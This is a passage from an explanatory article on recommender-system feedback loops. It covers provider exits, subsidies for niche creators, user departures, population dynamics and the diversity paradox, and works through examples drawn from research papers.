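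Users lose less from the subsidy if each further recommendation matters less to them than the one before. Suppose a user sees four items per epoch, and the t-th item counts for γ^(t−1) of its match value. With γ at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Replacing an item whose match value is 1 with one whose value is 0.6 lowers the user's total value by 0.4 in first place but by only 0.05 in last place. The provider gets one view either way. So the platform can give a user's first recommendation to their favourite provider and use a later one to keep someone else's favourite viable.

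Mladenov and colleagues tested this with about 900 users, who each received four recommendations, and 50 providers, each with a threshold of 9. The myopic policy kept an average of 11.8 providers at every value of γ.

| γ | Welfare, myopic | Welfare, matching | Greatest regret, myopic | Greatest regret, matching | Viable providers, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.49 | 18.02 | 10.17 | 7.24 | 47.2 |
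| 0.51 | 23.08 | 30.44 | 17.40 | 14.19 | 44.8 |
| 0.75 | 33.44 | 43.69 | 25.21 | 24.61 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 48.59 | 63.62 | 36.62 | 37.89 | 34.2 |

Regret is high under both policies because the benchmark gives each user all their favourite providers, regardless of the effect on everyone else. When later items count for little, matching helps even the user with the greatest regret. When every item counts equally (γ = 1), matching still raises total welfare, but it also slightly raises the greatest regret.

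The platform in this test made about 3,600 recommendations per epoch, far more than the 450 that all 50 providers together needed. The myopic policy still lost most providers because it gave so many recommendations to the same few. But the model gives a view in fourth place the same weight as one in first. If users mostly ignore the fourth item, putting a struggling provider there does users little harm but also does little to help the provider.

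### Which niches are worth saving?

A platform that maximises total welfare will let some niche providers leave. Ben-Porat and Torkan show this with two types of user and two providers, where each user gets a value of 1 from the right provider and 0 from the wrong one. Provider 2 needs 60 of every 100 recommendations to stay. If half of users want provider 2, the platform has to recommend it to about 10 in every 100 users who would get nothing from it. The average value per recommendation is then about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if provider 2 leaves. If only a tenth of users want provider 2, the platform has to recommend it to about 50 in every 100 users who would get nothing from it. The average is then about 0.5 if provider 2 stays and 0.9 if it leaves.

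The same reasoning gives a simple rule. Let a niche make up a share s of users, and let its provider need a larger share h of all recommendations. Other users have to fill the gap, h − s. If each of them loses d from the switch, and each niche user gains g from keeping the provider, the subsidy raises total welfare when

d · (h − s) < g · s

If each redirected user loses as much as each niche user gains (d = g), the niche has to supply more than half of its provider's threshold. If redirected users lose only a tenth as much, just over 9 per cent is enough. A niche therefore has better prospects when many other users like its content almost as much as their usual choice. A jazz provider might survive if the recommender sends it some blues listeners, but a provider in a rare language has no other users who could be redirected to it. Even the best policy by this standard leaves the most isolated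 users without their provider.

### Chance and missing information

Ben-Porat and Torkan relax the model's assumptions that the platform knows all tastes and that audiences never vary in size. In one of their examples, two providers each need 40 users in every 100 and expect 50 under the myopic policy, but in any given period there is a 3.5 per cent chance that one of them falls short. Because exits are permanent, the chance of losing a provider within 200 periods is 99.9 per cent. Mladenov and colleagues suggest aiming above each provider's threshold to leave a margin of safety.

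A platform that doesn't know users' tastes can keep every provider viable for a while, learn who likes what, and then decide which providers to keep. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that the average loss from having to learn shrinks towards zero over time if the platform knows how many recommendations each provider needs to stay and has enough to keep them all during the trial. Two simpler rules can fail permanently, because never supporting struggling providers loses valuable ones and keeping every provider wastes recommendations on content few people want.

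The problem is more serious when the platform doesn't know how many views each provider needs to stay. It can discover that a provider needs 60 views by letting it fall to 59, but by then the provider has left. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that a platform without this information can suffer a loss that never fades. Real platforms can see warning signs that the model leaves out, such as fewer uploads, and some providers return after a break. Both would make mistakes less harmful.

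### Changing tastes, newcomers and other platforms

These models also keep tastes fixed. Jazz listeners lose less than the models predict if they gradually come to enjoy the pop they get instead, and more if they enjoy it less with repetition. If their tastes do adapt, the harm is also harder to judge afterwards, because the platform's data would show listeners who are happy with pop.

A new provider can help niche users if it needs less engagement or appeals to more people than the one it replaces. Otherwise, it will leave too. In the six-user example, a similar provider in C's position would also attract only user 6 and leave after one period, so user 6 would depend on a stream of short-lived providers. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) lets the numbers of users and providers affect each other's growth, and still warns against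 myopic policies.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that the option of moving to a different platform is also missing. A user who follows a favourite provider elsewhere may lose very little, but the original platform loses both the user and the provider.

### When users leave too

*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to let users leave. The platform shows each user a fixed number of creators per period. A user leaves for good if any one of those creators is too poor a match, and a creator leaves if too few users see their work.

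In the paper's smallest example, creator 1 has two devoted users, creator 2 has three, and a sixth user likes both but prefers creator 2. Each creator needs three users to stay. The myopic policy sends the sixth user to creator 2, which yields engagement of about 5.87 in the first period but causes creator 1 to leave. The policy then offers creator 1's two users content that is worthless to them, so they leave too. Engagement falls to about 3.87 and stays there. Sending the sixth user to creator 1 would keep everyone and yield 5.5 in every period.

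One exit can also set off a long chain of others. Suppose creators and users alternate in a row, each user sees two creators, and each creator needs two users to stay. The creator at one end attracts only one user and leaves. That user's next option is too far along the row, so the user leaves too. The second creator is now one user short, and the process repeats. With 100 creators and 100 users, only two of each remain after about 200 periods, although matching them in neighbouring pairs would have kept them all. In other cases, all creators and users leave under the myopic policy.

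To check that these cases are not just unlucky arrangements, Huttenlocher and colleagues also place users and creators at random. When each user sees just over half of the creators, the myopic policy reaches on average at most 3 to 25 per cent of the best long-run engagement, depending on the number of creators. These bounds apply when the audience is large, users leave after a single poor match, and creators together need every recommendation the platform makes. Conditions are much more forgiving on a large video platform, where people see a tiny fraction of the creators and skip many suggestions.

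There is some evidence that exits spread. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the streaming site Twitch by Qian and Xie. After a star creator left, Qian and Xie found, viewing fell in the relevant categories and smaller creators of similar content put in less effort. The study concerns stars, so it doesn't establish that losing a niche creator has similar effects.

User exits also make it harder for the platform to plan ahead. If users never leave, the platform can use any user to support any provider, as long as it has enough recommendations to give out. If users leave after poor matches, only those who already like a provider's work well enough can support that provider, and keeping one provider can make it impossible to keep several others. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that it is then NP-hard in general to guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible engagement,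 however small that fraction is.

One proposed method starts with the creator who has the fewest potential viewers and assigns them every compatible user whose slate still has room. Creators with larger potential audiences come later because they can more easily do without some viewers. This method has no performance guarantee, but a refined version did well in simulations, including some where the myopic policy did badly. Another method groups similar users and creators into self-sufficient communities. Where such communities exist, it has a weak guarantee. With three-dimensional vectors and a match threshold of 0.5, it ensures only about 2 per cent of the best possible engagement.

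### Platforms that maximise revenue

The policies above maximise value or engagement over the long run, but a platform that maximises revenue may keep a different set of creators. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models subscription revenue. In its model, a developing creator gets traffic only if their capability is above a certain level, and even then their following stops growing before it reaches its natural limit.

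*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the exposure that is best for viewers with the exposure a market provides. Under the paper's conditions, the market excludes more of the least able creators and gives no creator more exposure than the viewers' optimum would. Because content must make money, the condition for survival is also stricter in categories with small audiences, so a niche creator can fail to meet it even if keeping them would make viewers better off.

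## When does serving the best match today also serve users in the long run?

Greedy ranking is also best in the long run if today's recommendations have no effect on what users can see later. If they do have an effect, greedy ranking can still be best, as long as no other ranking brings future gains that exceed its immediate cost. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, a paper from Facebook, express this as an inequality. Another ranking beats the greedy one when

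value lost now < Σ_k γ^k · (extra value k periods from now)

where γ is the discount factor.

Their simplest case has two users, two providers and two periods. Provider 1 stops after the first period whatever happens, while provider 2 makes another item if at least one user engages with its first. Suppose each user gets a value of 1 from provider 1's item and 0.4 from each of provider 2's, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The greedy policy shows both users provider 1's item in the first period, leaving nothing to show in the second. Sending one user to provider 2 instead reduces total value by 0.6 in the first period but gives both users an item worth 0.4 in the second, a discounted gain of 0.72. The redirected user loses 0.6 and later gains only 0.36, so the change raises total value only because the other user benefits too.

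Lada and colleagues point out that the two rankings can coincide even if providers respond to engagement. This happens if the platform gives the future very little weight, or if the providers who create the most value now also create the most value later.

Greedy ranking can also fail when providers don't respond. In an example from *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. Two types of user are equally common, and the platform can't tell them apart. Category 1 pleases the first type 95 per cent of the time and the second type 10 per cent. Category 2 pleases them 79 and 81 per cent of the time, respectively. The greedy policy always picks category 2, and users get about 4.0 good recommendations on average before leaving. Always picking category 1 raises the average to about 9.6, because users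 of the first type average 19 each.

Raising the overall average lowers the second type's average from 4.3 to 0.1. If the platform could identify each user's type, greedy ranking would give everyone their favourite category and reach an average of 11.6. Greedy ranking does badly here because the platform doesn't know each user's type.

### A model in which both sides grow and shrink

In the model of Mladenov and colleagues, providers either stay or leave for good. Kiyohara and colleagues instead let the numbers of users and providers rise and fall gradually. They sort users into groups with similar tastes, and providers into groups such as genres. In the notation used here, λ_k is the number of users in group k and μ_l is the number of providers in group l. The policy π_kl is the share of group k's recommendations that go to provider group l. Three equations describe what happens within a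 period:

q_kl = b_kl + f_kl(μ_l)

s_k = Σ_l π_kl · q_kl

e_l = Σ_k π_kl · λ_k

The first equation gives the value that users in group k get from provider group l. It has a fixed part b, the basic match between the two groups, and a part f, the population effect, which grows with the number of providers. The population effect arises because a recommender with more sports channels to choose from can find better sports videos. The second equation gives the users' satisfaction, the average value of what they see, and the third gives the providers' exposure.

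Two more equations describe how the populations change from one period to the next:

λ_k(next) = (1 − η_k) · λ_k + η_k · U_k(s_k)

μ_l(next) = (1 − η_l) · μ_l + η_l · P_l(e_l)

U_k(s_k) is the number of users the platform could sustain at the current level of satisfaction, and P_l(e_l) is the number of providers it could sustain at the current level of exposure. Kiyohara and colleagues call these the reference populations. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a group's size moves towards its reference population. If a group has 1,000 users, a reference population of 1,500 and an η of 0.1, it grows to 1,050 in the next period.

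The same equations describe groups that each adjust their size to raise their own payoff. Suppose a user group of size λ gets a payoff of λ · U − λ²/2, where the second term is the loss from crowding. Adding one more member changes the payoff by about U − λ, so the group gains by growing when λ is below its reference U and by shrinking when λ is above it. If the group moves a fraction η of the way toward U each period, its size follows the first of the two update equations. The same reasoning gives the second.

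Welfare is the sum of λ_k · s_k over all user groups, so it rises when users become more satisfied or when more users join. A new user's full satisfaction therefore counts toward welfare, even if that user was almost as happy elsewhere.

### How the starting point can decide the outcome

Kiyohara and colleagues give an example with one user group and one provider group, with both populations measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference populations are

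U = σ(4 · (2μ − 1))

P = σ(3 · (2λ − 1))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve. Each side responds strongly to the other in the middle of the range and weakly at the ends. There are three equilibria, or states in which neither population changes. Users and providers can be at about 0.03 and 0.06, at 0.5 and 0.5, or at 0.97 and 0.94. The table follows the populations from different starting points, with η set to 0.5.

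| Start (users, providers) | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.07, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.97, 0.94 |

The middle state lasts only if nothing disturbs it. If the number of providers drops by 0.01, the reference population of users drops by 0.02. That drop in users would lower the reference population of providers by 0.03, three times the original drop. Users also respond more steeply to providers than providers do to users, so an extra user can't quite make up for a missing provider. A platform that starts with users at 0.55 and providers at 0.45 collapses, while one that starts with users at 0.45 and providers at 0.55 grows.

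With only one provider group, the recommender has nothing to choose between, so no ranking policy could have prevented the collapse. The example also depends on the S-shape. There is only one equilibrium if both sides respond with diminishing returns throughout and the platform offers users something even when the group has no providers.

Competition between platforms can produce the same pattern without an S-shaped response. In a model from *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026), each buyer and seller chooses one of two platforms and gets a payoff proportional to the number of people from the other group there. The outcome is stable when everyone uses the same platform, whichever one it is. A balanced split is fragile, because a few extra buyers on one platform make it better for sellers, who then attract more buyers. The model has no fees, and nobody can use both platforms.

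Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, find that a market where popularity influences what users try can have several end states. If the quality of every item is fixed and this influence is moderate, the market settles in the same place wherever it starts. But when creators adjust quality in response to their popularity, the market's starting point can affect where it settles.

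Kiyohara and colleagues also argue that spreading exposure across provider groups rules out polarised outcomes, in which a few groups flourish and the rest shrink. They derive a condition for an equilibrium to be stable and observe that, when populations are small, policies that concentrate exposure meet it more easily. But by this condition, the middle state in their own example counts as stable, even though small disturbances to it grow. Their simulations are better evidence than their proof that spreading exposure prevents polarisation.

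### When is the greedy policy best?

Suppose there is one user group, all responses are linear, and every provider group improves at the same rate as it grows. If provider group l gets a share p_l of recommendations, its gain in quality is proportional to p_l. Users see that group's content in a share p_l of their recommendations, so their average gain is proportional to

Σ_l p_l²

This sum is 1 if one group gets all the exposure and 1/2 if two groups split it evenly. The greedy policy sends everyone to the group with the best basic match, which maximizes both the average match and this sum, so no other policy can do better.

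Kiyohara and colleagues prove a related result by comparing the greedy policy, which here ranks by the basic match b, with policies that choose a provider group at random a fraction ε of the time. With one user group, long-run welfare always falls as ε rises. With several, they prove only that welfare lies between two bounds that both fall as ε rises. The bounds are close together if the population effects are weak. If they are far apart, welfare could rise with ε even though both bounds fall.

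Random recommendations can serve users better in the long run than the greedy policy, which gives each user the best match today. Suppose there are four user groups, each with a number of users equal to its satisfaction, and each unit of users sent to a provider group raises its quality by 0.3. At first, three of the user groups get almost nothing from either provider group A or provider group B, and the fourth gets almost exactly 1 from either. The first three very slightly prefer A and the fourth very slightly prefers B, so the greedy policy sends them to different provider groups. Only B grows, because the three groups sent to A have almost no users, and long-run welfare is about 2.04. Random recommendations send the fourth group to both A and B, which makes both good enough to attract the other users, and welfare rises to 2.31.

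The theorem also doesn't cover policies that concentrate exposure more than the greedy one does. Suppose user group 1 prefers provider group A and user group 2 prefers provider group B. Each user group gets a basic match of 1 from its preferred provider group and 0.9 from the other. Each unit of users now raises a provider group's quality by 0.2.

| Policy | Satisfaction, group 1 | Satisfaction, group 2 | Long-run welfare |
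|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.82 |
| Each group to its favourite | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| Everyone to A | 1.63 | 1.53 | 5.02 |

Pooling everyone's attention makes A so much better that even the users who preferred B gain. The policy with the highest long-run welfare can therefore support fewer kinds of provider than the greedy policy, and it can also harm users with different tastes. If group 2 gets a basic match of only 0.5 from A, sending everyone to A still raises total welfare from 3.13 to 3.25, but group 2's satisfaction falls from 1.25 to 1.

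In practice, a greedy recommender would rank by current quality, including any gains from growth. In the table's example, it could settle on either of the last two policies. If each group starts with its favourite, group 2 gets 1.25 from B and would get 1.15 from A, so it stays with B. If everyone starts with A, group 2 gets 1.53 from A and would get 1 from B, so it stays with A.

### A provider group that improves with attention

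The greedy policy can also fail with a single user group if some provider groups improve more than others. Kiyohara and colleagues show this with two provider groups. The first has a basic match of 1 and never improves. The second starts at 0.9 and improves as it grows. If p is the share of recommendations that go to the first group, the greedy policy sets p = 1 because that group is the better match at the start.

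The second group's size is proportional to its exposure, (1 − p) · λ, where λ is the number of users. Users see it in a share 1 − p of their recommendations, so its growth adds to their satisfaction in proportion to (1 − p)² · λ. With user numbers proportional to satisfaction, and the strength of the whole loop set to 0.4, measuring λ relative to its level under the greedy policy gives

λ = 0.9 + 0.1p + 0.4 · (1 − p)² · λ

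and therefore

λ = (0.9 + 0.1p) / (1 − 0.4 · (1 − p)²)

Average satisfaction changes by the same factor as the number of users, so welfare relative to the greedy policy is the square of this expression.

| Share to first group, p | Users and satisfaction, relative to greedy | Welfare, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
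| 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Departing from the greedy policy lowers welfare unless the platform redirects at least 25 per cent of recommendations. The loss from sending users to a worse match grows in proportion to the share redirected, while the benefit grows with the square of that share, so welfare is lowest at about 13 per cent. A platform that redirected 10 per cent of its recommendations and waited for the populations to settle would see welfare fall by 1.2 per cent, and could easily conclude that the second group wasn't worth supporting.

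Welfare is 2.25 at p = 0 because there are 50 per cent more users and each is 50 per cent more satisfied. The best policy in this example is as concentrated as the greedy one, but it supports a different provider group.

A greedy recommender ranks by current quality, so the second group, which starts at 0.9, gets no exposure and never improves. If its quality had already grown to just above 1, the recommender would choose it, and its quality would then climb to 1.5. Kiyohara and colleagues suggest that new product categories and new technologies may fit this pattern, with low quality at first but room to grow.

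### Policy regret and population regret

Kiyohara and colleagues divide a policy's shortfall from the best long-run policy into two parts. Policy regret is the welfare a platform loses now by not giving its current users the best matches available from its current providers. Population regret is the welfare it loses because its populations of users and providers are less valuable than those the best long-run policy would have built. Both parts are totals for the whole platform, whereas Mladenov and colleagues use "regret" for an individual user's loss.

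Let G(x) be the welfare from greedy ranking when the populations are x, and let x* be the populations under the best long-run policy. Then, in each period,

population regret = G(x*) − G(x)

policy regret = G(x) − actual welfare

The full formula averages these over time and adjusts for any immediate value that the best long-run policy gives up. In the example with two provider groups, this adjustment is zero once the populations settle.

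| Share to first group, p | Welfare | Policy regret | Population regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy policy has no policy regret by definition, so all of its loss is population regret. A platform that measures only how well it serves its current users from its current providers would not detect this loss. An even split does slightly worse by that measure but better overall.

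### The look-ahead policy

To reduce population regret, Kiyohara and colleagues propose a look-ahead policy that optimises for the populations the platform is heading towards. For each candidate policy, the platform calculates the satisfaction and exposure that policy would produce with the current populations, and then the reference populations that would follow. It estimates welfare if it served those reference populations greedily, and chooses the candidate with the highest estimate.

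In the example with two provider groups, suppose the platform has settled into the greedy policy, so the second group has no providers. If the platform switched entirely to the second group, satisfaction would drop to 0.9 at first, and so would the reference number of users. But the second group's projected quality would be 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Projected welfare is therefore 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, compared with 1 for not switching, so the look-ahead policy switches. After the populations adjust, welfare reaches 2.25.

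The look-ahead policy doesn't always find the best outcome, because it uses a single projection from current conditions. With a loop strength of 0.15 instead of 0.4, supporting the second group would eventually raise welfare by 12 per cent. But projected welfare is only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the policy stays with the first group. In this example, it misses a worthwhile switch when the loop strength is between 0.10 and about 0.21.

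Finding the best candidate is also difficult. Kiyohara and colleagues improve the policy in small steps, following the slope of projected welfare, and they note that it may have several peaks. With a strength of 0.4, projected welfare falls at first as the platform moves away from p = 1, so a search that starts at p = 1 could get stuck there.

A real platform would also have to estimate the response functions. The paper estimates them by running a partly random policy for a while, recording how satisfaction, exposure and the populations change, and fitting curves to the results. If the platform knows η, it can calculate a group's reference population from how much the group's size changed in one period. A group that grows from 1,000 to 1,050 with an η of 0.1 must have a reference population of 1,500.

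### Two simulated platforms

Kiyohara and colleagues compared the look-ahead policy, the greedy policy, mixtures of the two, and uniform random recommendations. Their first simulation used artificial data for 20 user groups and 20 provider groups. As provider groups grew, they improved in different aspects of quality, such as visuals or humour, and user groups differed in which aspects they cared about. All responses had diminishing returns, and the look-ahead policy was given the exact response functions.

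After 200 periods, the greedy policy had lost providers and did worse than random recommendations. Random recommendations kept the most providers, but the look-ahead policy produced higher welfare. It gave each provider group enough exposure to grow while still accounting for users' tastes. According to Kiyohara and colleagues, the look-ahead policy beat the greedy one whether the platform's starting populations were small or large.

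The second simulation used KuaiRec, a dataset of 4.7 million interactions between 1,411 users and 3,326 short videos. A model trained on how much of each video people watched predicted the matches, and each video counted as one provider. To estimate the benefit of a larger provider group, Kiyohara and colleagues put the group's videos in random order and found the best match among the first few. They repeated this with larger numbers of videos and averaged the results over ten random orders. The policies used estimated response functions, which were fitted after ten periods of partly random recommendations and updated as more data came in.

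This time, the greedy policy beat random recommendations. Once the populations had settled, the look-ahead policy roughly matched the greedy policy on welfare, and it kept almost as many providers as random recommendations did. All the mixtures of the two policies did well, and the best policy tested was a mixture with a weight of 0.6 on look-ahead and 0.4 on greedy. The population effects in this simulation were neither linear nor identical, so the greedy policy doesn't need those conditions to perform well.

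Kiyohara and colleagues attribute the difference between the two simulations to how early the benefit of more providers levels off. In the artificial data, it levels off at around 100 providers per group. Suppose a platform has enough exposure to support 300 providers. If all the exposure goes to one group, the last 200 providers add almost nothing. If it is split among three groups of 100, each group reaches nearly its full quality, and users can choose the one that suits them best. In the KuaiRec simulation, the benefit levelled off less sharply, so concentrating exposure wasted less of it.

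This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two simulations also differ in how users' tastes relate to the provider groups. A cleaner test would change only the point at which the benefit levels off. The KuaiRec results also provide little evidence of how real users and providers respond. The viewing data determined the matches and the benefit of having more videos to choose from, but the rules for how satisfaction and exposure change the populations are assumptions.

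## What does training on the platform's own data add to the loop?

Most of the models so far assume that the platform knows what users like. Real platforms have to estimate this from clicks, plays and purchases, which depend on what the platform chose to show. This creates a second loop, which can run even if no provider adds or removes an item. The platform collects more data on an item that many users see, so the recommender predicts with more confidence that people like it and shows it again.

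### Two equally good items

Suppose items A and B would each please 60 per cent of users. The platform estimates the share of viewers who like an item as

(likes + 1) / (views + 2)

so an item without data starts at 0.5. An editor featured A at launch, and six of its first ten viewers liked it. A's estimate is therefore 7/12, or 0.58, while B's is still 0.5. A greedy recommender shows A, and unless A has a run of bad luck, its estimate settles at about 0.6 and B never gets a viewer. The same would happen if B could have pleased 90 per cent of users, because the platform has no way to find out.

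Training on the platform's own data corrects overestimates of an item's appeal but can leave underestimates in place forever. The platform keeps showing an item it overrates and collects the data that will bring the estimate down, but it stops showing an item it underrates and so stops collecting the data that could correct the estimate.

The platform's data cover only what users had a chance to see, a problem called exposure bias. A user who never clicked on an item may have disliked it or never seen it, and a model that treats both cases as dislike will underrate the item.

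Exposure bias can lead to popularity bias because models are cautious about items with little data. In a matrix factorisation with a single dimension, suppose every user's number is 1 and everyone who tries an item likes it. The number that the model learns for the item is then

n / (n + c)

where n is the number of interactions and c is a penalty that stops the model from reading too much into a few of them. With c = 10, an item with 5 interactions scores 0.33, while an equally good one with 100 scores 0.91.

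A new item has n = 0, so its score is 0. This is the cold-start problem, and it mainly affects collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the behaviour of many. A system that uses descriptions, such as genre or cast, can score a new item immediately, but only as accurately as the description predicts taste. Cold start is probably hardest on new providers, because an established provider has other items that bring in an audience in the meantime.

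Perfect prediction would stop this loop. If the platform knew that A and B each please 60 per cent of users, past views would no longer affect their scores. But the supply loop would continue, as it does in the simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, because providers would still respond to the attention they get. Showing B to a few users could correct a wrong estimate but might not give B's provider enough engagement to stay.

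### How far can this loop go with a fixed catalogue?

An early model of the data loop comes from Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Customers arrive one at a time and buy one of two products, white or black. Without recommendations, each would buy white with probability p. The store recommends whichever product has sold more to similar customers, and each customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is

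p · (1 − r) + r if white leads

p · (1 − r) if black leads

White's share of sales eventually settles at one of these two values. It can settle at the first only if that value is above one half, since otherwise white could not stay in the lead, and at the second only if that value is below one half.

| p | r | White's final share if white leads (per cent) | White's final share if black leads (per cent) |
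|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 93 | Not possible |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 85 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 |

In the second row, black ends up ahead 27 per cent of the time, although customers would buy white 70 per cent of the time without recommendations. In the third row, a lead for black makes sales more even than they would be without recommendations (45 to 55 instead of 60 to 40). But averaged over both outcomes, recommendations increase concentration for nearly all values of p and r.

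The data loop does not create a monopoly here unless everyone follows the recommender, because customers who ignore the recommendation still buy the product that falls behind. In the last row, two equally good products end up with 75 and 25 per cent of sales. But if each provider needs 30 per cent to stay viable, the one with 25 per cent leaves and the other gets everything. The data loop can therefore reduce a provider's sales enough for the supply loop to remove it.

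### More variety for each user, less overall

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. Customers preferred products close to their tastes but at first knew mostly the mainstream ones and a few near their interests. A recommendation made them aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. With no recommender, the Gini coefficient of sales was 0.72. A basic collaborative filter, which suggested the most popular product among similar customers, raised it to 0.81.

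A second version favoured products that were popular among similar customers but not among customers overall. The average customer then bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, but the Gini coefficient still rose slightly, to 0.74, because customers tended to discover the same new products. Researchers call this combination of higher individual diversity and lower aggregate diversity the diversity paradox.

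The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the details. When a recommendation only told customers that a product existed, without making them more likely to choose it, the second version lowered the Gini by 1.4 per cent. The effect also depended on what the recommender replaced. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini of 0.85, so replacing that list with either recommender would have made sales less concentrated.

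### What retraining changes

Each time a platform retrains its model, the model learns from choices that earlier recommendations influenced. To study the effect, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. New items arrived at a constant rate, whatever users chose. They compared four standard types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that had access to each item's true value to each user.

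To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. If two users consumed 10 different items between them and had 6 in common, they would score 0.6.

When the systems trained only once, paired users at first became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference faded. When the systems retrained every round, users grew increasingly alike without a corresponding gain in utility. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal also tended to be more similar to their partners. This correlation fits the idea that the model treats people with unusual tastes like their more typical neighbours, but doesn't prove it.

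The two cases also differed in when recommendations began. The systems that retrained started recommending after 10 rounds instead of 50, so they had less data at the start and more time to influence users. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating recommenders, includes a case study comparing single and repeated training in the same way.

Recommenders that make users similarly alike can still differ in how much they concentrate consumption. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, matrix factorisation and a system based on item descriptions made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

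### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues tested the diversity paradox using real records of purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 Amazon shoppers and plays of 9,254 artists by 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. Simulated users were active on the same days as the real ones and chose the same number of items. With probability η, a user picked from a list of 20 recommendations, favouring items with higher scores. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a set of items that were 40 per cent popular, 40 per cent familiar to that user and 20 per cent unfamiliar. The recommender was retrained every month for two years.

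The study ran eight algorithms at five values of η, from 0 (nobody follows recommendations) to 1 (everybody always does). On Amazon, aggregate diversity generally fell as η rose. SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items, had the largest effect, raising the Gini coefficient of purchases from 0.71 at η = 0 to 0.95 at η = 1. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, had a much smaller effect and increased sales of some niche items.

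On Last.fm, the effect on aggregate diversity was small, and ItemKNN left listening more evenly spread than the other algorithms. The most popular music gained plays mainly because existing listeners returned to it more often, and it attracted almost no new listeners. The overlap between users' choices rose by at most 15 per cent between η = 0 and η = 1, whereas on Amazon it more than doubled under three algorithms. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger and more fragmented range of music. In both datasets, aggregate concentration grew throughout the two years but at a slowing rate, which suggests it was approaching a limit.

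Individual diversity fell over time in every population, so Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the paradox comes largely from comparing populations at the end of a simulation instead of following each one through time. But diversity also fell at η = 0, and two features of the study could explain this. First, when users choose independently, 80 per cent of their options are popular or familiar. Second, the study measures individual diversity with a Gini coefficient that covers only items the user has already consumed. Someone who plays five songs once each has a Gini of 0. If they then play one of them five more times, it rises to 0.4, although they have not given up any of the others. If the measure covers a user's whole history, as its definition implies, a user's measured diversity can fall simply because their history gets longer.

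The evidence on aggregate diversity is stronger because it compares the same simulated shoppers with and without recommendations.

### When early reactions decide later exposure

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 users of a social network over 60 days. Posts expire after 72 hours. No post is better than any other, and users pick posts at random from a feed of ten, so any link between a post's early reactions and its later exposure must come from the rule that builds the feed.

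The correlation in the table compares posts' ranking by early reactions with their ranking by later exposure. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The feeds labelled "followed" reserve 60 per cent of their places for accounts the user follows. The mixed score combines recency, followed accounts, past interactions, shared topics and the behaviour of similar users.

| Feed | Correlation | Gini, posts | Posts shown (per cent) | Gini, creators | Creators shown (per cent) |
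|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Not meaningful | 0.68 | 38 | 0.26 | 100 |
| Most reactions first | Nearly 1 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.73 | 51 |
| Liked by similar users | Below 0.02 | 0.19 | 99.7 | 0.24 | 100 |
| Followed, newest first | Below 0.09 | 0.57 | 93 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Followed, most reactions first | About 0.5 | 0.84 | 74 | 0.72 | 100 |
| Mixed score | Below 0.16 | 0.46 | 98 | 0.42 | 100 |

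When the feed ranked all posts by reactions, the correlation reached 0.98 after only ten hours. Fewer than 2 per cent of posts appeared in anyone's feed, and about half of creators were invisible. The ranking counted dislikes as well as likes, so even dislikes helped a post. When the feed showed the newest posts first, posts dropped out of it before early reactions could make a difference.

Reserving places for followed accounts weakened the link between early reactions and later exposure, but creators were still about as unequal as under the overall popularity ranking. The advantage went to creators who already had many connections. In a network where everyone had a similar number of connections, the Gini for creators under this feed was 0.43, compared with 0.72 in the table.

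The feed based on similar users spread exposure almost evenly, which seems to contradict the earlier results for collaborative filtering. Morini and colleagues warn against applying this result to real platforms. In their model, users react at random and posts soon disappear, so the algorithm never has a stable set of popular items to learn from. On a real platform, many people like the same things, and their shared history gives those items an advantage.

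### Which algorithms do better over repeated training?

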